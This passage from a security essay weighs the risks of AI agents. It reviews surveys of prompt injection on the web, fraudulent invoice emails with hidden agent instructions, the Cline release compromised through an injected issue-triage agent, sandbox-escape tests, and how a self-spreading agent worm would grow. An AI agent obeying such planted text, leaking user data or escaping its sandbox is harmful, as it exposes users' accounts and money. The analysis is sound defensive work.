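Some injections had more than one purpose, so they appear in more than one row. Site owners themselves had placed about four fifths of the injections found in the main archive, often to keep automated visitors away. Most of the injected text was invisible to human readers.

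The researchers also gave 100 of these injections to 13 models, in four formats, and asked each model to summarise the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received plain text followed it in 8% of runs, while commercial models such as GPT followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

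Suppose an agent reads 100 randomly chosen pages every working day, or 25,000 a year. It would encounter a prompt injection of any kind about once every five years. At the commercial models' rate of 0.6%, it would follow one about once every 800 years, and the result would probably be a strange summary. Someone whose agent mostly reads well-known sites therefore faces little risk from the web's background level of prompt injection, at least as of October 2025.

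But attackers choose their targets, so a stranger who wants Maria's password-reset link will write to Maria rather than pick a page at random. The test also covered only summaries. An agent with tools can do more damage than one that only writes summaries, though it may also have more safeguards.

The search could have missed a lot. Khodayari and colleagues could not see most pages behind a login, where agents do much of their personal work. Their list of phrases would miss unusual wording and most other languages. A site can also show planted text only to agents, so the crawler that built the archive would not see it.

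At least one large company has aimed prompt injections at agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents With Requests for Sensitive Local Data* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts asking for local data and for their operating instructions. The company said the prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures and that it would stop sending them. Khodayari and colleagues would probably have classed the purpose as defensive, but an agent that complied would still have disclosed its user's private data.

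In April 2026 Google described a similar search, which also found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and efforts to deter AI visitors. A few injections tried to steal data, and some contained commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google judged them crude and unlikely to work. The two studies' agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both searched the same public archive, Common Crawl, and began with familiar phrases, so they would tend to miss the same injections.

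Google also repeated its search on older and newer versions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace the number would triple in a year, but Google didn't publish the page counts, and a 32% rise means little if it started from a few dozen pages.

### Criminals and email agents

Later reports describe more purposeful attempts. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

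*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a series of fraudulent emails that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October. Most went to financial controllers. The messages appeared to come from the founder or chief executive of the recipient's company and asked for payment of an invoice for about $88,000, with a 10% discount that was about to expire. Besides this ordinary invoice fraud, they contained invisible instructions for any agent that summarised or acted on the recipient's mail.

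Adding invisible text to a message takes a criminal almost no effort. The messages therefore show that criminals think some companies let agents handle invoices, but not that the trick works often enough to be profitable. If a company's agent can only draft replies, a person would still have to act before any money was sent, though that person might see a summary the attacker had influenced.

### The Cline release

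The February 2026 compromise of Cline, a coding assistant, is the clearest case of an attack through an AI agent reaching ordinary users. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a problem report to Cline's makers, and the agent that sorted the reports could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands where the agent ran.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
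| 21 December 2025 | Cline puts the agent to work |
| 1 January 2026 | The security researcher Adnan Khan privately reports the flaw |
| 28 January | An attacker submits a report with a planted instruction, according to the security firm grith.ai |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 17 February | Someone uses a stolen token to publish a false release |

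The agent worked in a temporary environment and had no permission to change Cline's code. But it shared stored files with another automated job, which prepared releases and held the passwords for publishing them. Like OpenAI's agents with their package service, the agent was connected to something with more authority than it had.

Cline tried to cancel the exposed tokens on 9 February but deleted the wrong one. The page it used to check showed no active tokens, although one of the exposed ones still worked. Eight days later somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. Cline withdrew that version after about eight hours.

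Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports roughly 4,000 downloads of the compromised package, a figure from the security company StepSecurity. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages and one developer can download the same package several times. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations on the day of the attack.

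Cline calls the added program, OpenClaw, legitimate and says nobody's data was taken, while Krebs on Security describes it as a rogue agent with full access to the system. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenClaw is a genuine product and its users normally decide whether to give it access to their computers. The known harm seems to be some annoyance and cleanup.

That outcome depended on the attacker, who could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords from everyone who installed the release. A sandbox around Cline's commands on the user's computer would not have helped, because the extra program came with the installation, before Cline ran any commands. A sandbox at the company behind Cline could have helped, if the company had kept the agent's files separate from those of the release job.

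Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using permanent tokens for these releases. It also now tests whether cancelled tokens have stopped working.

### The case for tolerating the risk

Someone who considers these risks tolerable can point out that agents have been widely used for more than a year with few known large losses. The Cline attacker reached thousands of downloads but did little harm. Researchers rather than criminals found most of the publicly known flaws in agent sandboxes, and companies usually fixed them. In October 2026, for example, Willison described a flaw in the sandbox ChatGPT uses to display small web applications, which could have let a malicious link take private data from another user's account. Parameter Labs reported the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it and paid $5,000.

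Attackers also have easier targets than a sandboxed agent, and few criminals need to defeat a virtual machine while weak passwords are common. Krebs on Security relays Amazon's account of an attacker with little technical skill who used several AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries in five weeks. The attacker looked for exposed control pages and weak passwords, and moved on whenever a system was better protected.

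James Wilson, an editor at the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on their own devices with no isolation. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly expects companies to adopt such agents whatever the risks, because they are so useful. If both are right, a leaky sandbox should be compared with the same agent running freely on the same laptop, which is clearly worse, rather than with a perfect sandbox or a world in which nobody uses agents.

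Anthropic also considers what companies lose by not using agents. Its engineers argue that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the balance of risk and reward "tips heavily toward adoption", provided that companies can limit the damage agents can do. They accept that some risk will always remain. Anthropic sells agents, so its support for adoption is unsurprising, but the argument is sound for any task where the possible loss is small and the time saved is large.

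The comparison with no sandbox assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people would use the agent in the same way with or without one. Suppose a sandbox prevents 80% of harmful incidents, but its owner now feels safe enough to run the agent five times as often. The expected number of incidents is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 times the original number. The owner is no safer, but gets five times as much work done, which may be worthwhile.

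### Why few known losses may mislead

Many losses may never be discovered, because a data leak often leaves no sign. Cline couldn't see a working token on the page that was supposed to list it. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that, in the disclosed break-ins, outside investigators were still finding traces of agents' activity on public websites in late September. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the known incidents may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

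Losses can also be delayed. The false release came 47 days after Khan privately warned Cline, and a thief who copies a password may wait much longer before using or selling it.

The argument that attackers will choose easier targets depends on what an attack costs. According to Alderson, finding a flaw used to be so expensive that nobody bothered with an obscure program on a few hundred computers. If an AI system can find such flaws cheaply, an attacker can collect a hundred of them, each with a hundred possible victims, and have 10,000 targets. Google similarly expects more prompt injection, because capable agents are more valuable to attack and criminals can now automate much of the work. In the attack on network devices that Krebs on Security describes, the attacker did avoid well-protected systems, but AI had allowed one person with little skill to attack hundreds of other systems.

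Attacks become cheaper still if agents pass them on. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will spread planted instructions that copy themselves, though Green knew of no case outside a test. Such an attack would be a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. It grows only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average:

new hijacks per agent = agents it contacts × chance that each one obeys

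If a hijacked agent writes to 50 others and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying, it hijacks an average of 0.05 agents, and the worm soon dies out. If the chance is 5%, the average is 2.5, and the tenth round alone would hijack about 9,500 agents. This example is invented, but it shows why a worm could remain theoretical for years and then spread within hours. The models' resistance to prompt injection would only have to fall below a threshold, without failing completely. Many of the agents would also run the same few models, so a text that worked on one would probably work on others.

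The last objection to relying on years without an escape is that the models used in those years were too weak to escape. Dinaburg says that the answer to whether an agent could escape from a VM was for a long time "no, absolutely not", more recently "maybe, after a while", and after the test "yes, and quickly".

Newer models resist planted instructions better, so an upgrade may reduce one risk while increasing another. But an attacker can use a new model to write the malicious code even if the victim's agent runs on an old one.

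### What an uneventful year is worth

Suppose we initially think an agent is equally likely to be safe, with one harmful incident per 1,000 users each year, or risky, with one per 10 users. How much should a year without a known incident change our minds?

| Record for one year | Chance of it if the agent is safe | Chance of it if the agent is risky | Resulting belief that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
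| One user, who would notice any incident | 99.9% | 90% | 53% |
| 1,000 users, who would notice any incident | 37% | Almost zero | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 users, who notice one incident in 100 | 99% | 37% | 73% |

One user learns almost nothing from a year without incidents, while a thousand users can learn a great deal, but only if they would have noticed any harm. A record without incidents is therefore better evidence about deleted inboxes, which people notice at once, than about stolen files.

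The calculation assumes that next year will be like this one, which may be roughly true of accidents as long as the model and the tasks stay the same. Attacks may become more common, because criminals can start at any time and a large number of users with valuable accounts gives them a reason to.

A good record can also make people more trusting. Summer Yue trusted OpenClaw with a real inbox after it had behaved well on a small one, and the testers in Anthropic's study grew less careful after dozens of harmless commands. Anthropic now gives Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier. Better models and safeguards may justify this, but an agent's good record with little access doesn't show how much damage it could do with more.

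Familiarity doesn't always make people careless. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than new users do, perhaps because they have learned where it tends to go wrong. A record without incidents does the most harm when people treat it as a reason to stop checking, because they are then less likely to notice an incident that would change their minds.

### Where the experts disagree

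Several of the people who write about these risks seem to contradict one another, partly because they have different agents in mind.

| Who | Agent they have in mind | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dinaburg | One that can research and attack software for hours | An ordinary VM may not hold it |
| Anthropic's engineers | One that does daily work for developers and office staff | Limit the possible damage and use it |
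| Green | Personal agents that exchange messages | Separate sandboxes may not stop an attack from spreading |
| Martin Fowler | One with access to a person's email | Full access is too risky for most people now |
| Willison and Rehberger | A coding agent that works unattended | Put it in a sandbox and don't rely on the model |

Dinaburg describes an agent that downloads and builds software, searches for flaws and sets up its own services. He recommends treating it as an "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and patient attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service. The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees, quoting Dinaburg's conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) and saying of the idea, "It won't work."

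In *Agentic Email*, Fowler, a software developer and author, worries instead about an agent that needs no skill at attacking software because it already has access to the mailbox. Fowler suspected in February 2026 that "we all may be living in a false sense of security", but acknowledged that this might be alarmist. A stronger VM would address only Dinaburg's concern, and a read-only mail account would address only Fowler's.

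CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, says that a sandbox controls whether an agent can reach a service, while the agent's permissions should control what it may do there. In CoSAI's example, the makers of a gym-booking agent had limited which service it could contact, but not whose reservations it could change. On this view, people who argue about the strength of the sandbox are often discussing the wrong control.

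Green connects the two concerns in a passage that Willison quotes. He notes that OpenAI's agents influenced one another through a shared package service despite running in separate sandboxes. He then asks the reader to replace that service with email, Slack and shared documents, and the test agents with people's personal agents. That setup, he writes, has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". The attack could spread even if every sandbox worked perfectly, because the agents would pass it on through messages that their owners allow them to send. The argument extrapolates from a demonstration and an observed incident to an attack that has not happened so far.

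Some of the disagreements are about facts. Dinaburg and Anthropic can both be right about what they saw, even though Dinaburg's test seems to contradict Anthropic's report of dependable hypervisors, because Dinaburg was deliberately attacking a different VM.

People also disagree about how new the danger is. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believes that a freely available model from 2025, with the right software around it, could have escaped a sandbox like OpenAI's and broken into most networks. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. If he is right about the 2025 models, attackers have had such models for a year or more without causing a known wave of similar break-ins, which gives some support to those who find the risk tolerable. It would also mean that a company can't protect a weak sandbox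 by avoiding the newest models.

The sharpest factual dispute is over Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's outside testers recorded no successful prompt injections against recent Claude models in this mode, but in August Johann Rehberger published an attack that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Claude never obeyed a planted instruction in Rehberger's attack. The attacker's files misled Claude about what its own code would do, which a prompt injection test would not have covered. But a user who took the testers' result to mean that auto mode was safe against attackers would have been wrong.

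In February, Fowler wrote that attackers were not "hammering on this today", but by October criminals were sending fraudulent invoices with instructions for email agents. Attacks are therefore no longer only theoretical. Still, none of the large disasters he feared is publicly known, and the evidence does not yet include measurable losses.

Fowler and Anthropic might give different advice even if they agreed on all the facts. Anthropic's engineers have in mind a company that benefits from thousands of hours of work and can absorb an occasional failure. Fowler calls email the "nerve center" of his life, and one stolen account could harm a private person more than years of faster replies would help. He thinks safety may require a less capable agent, and that people who choose the more capable one must accept some responsibility for what happens.
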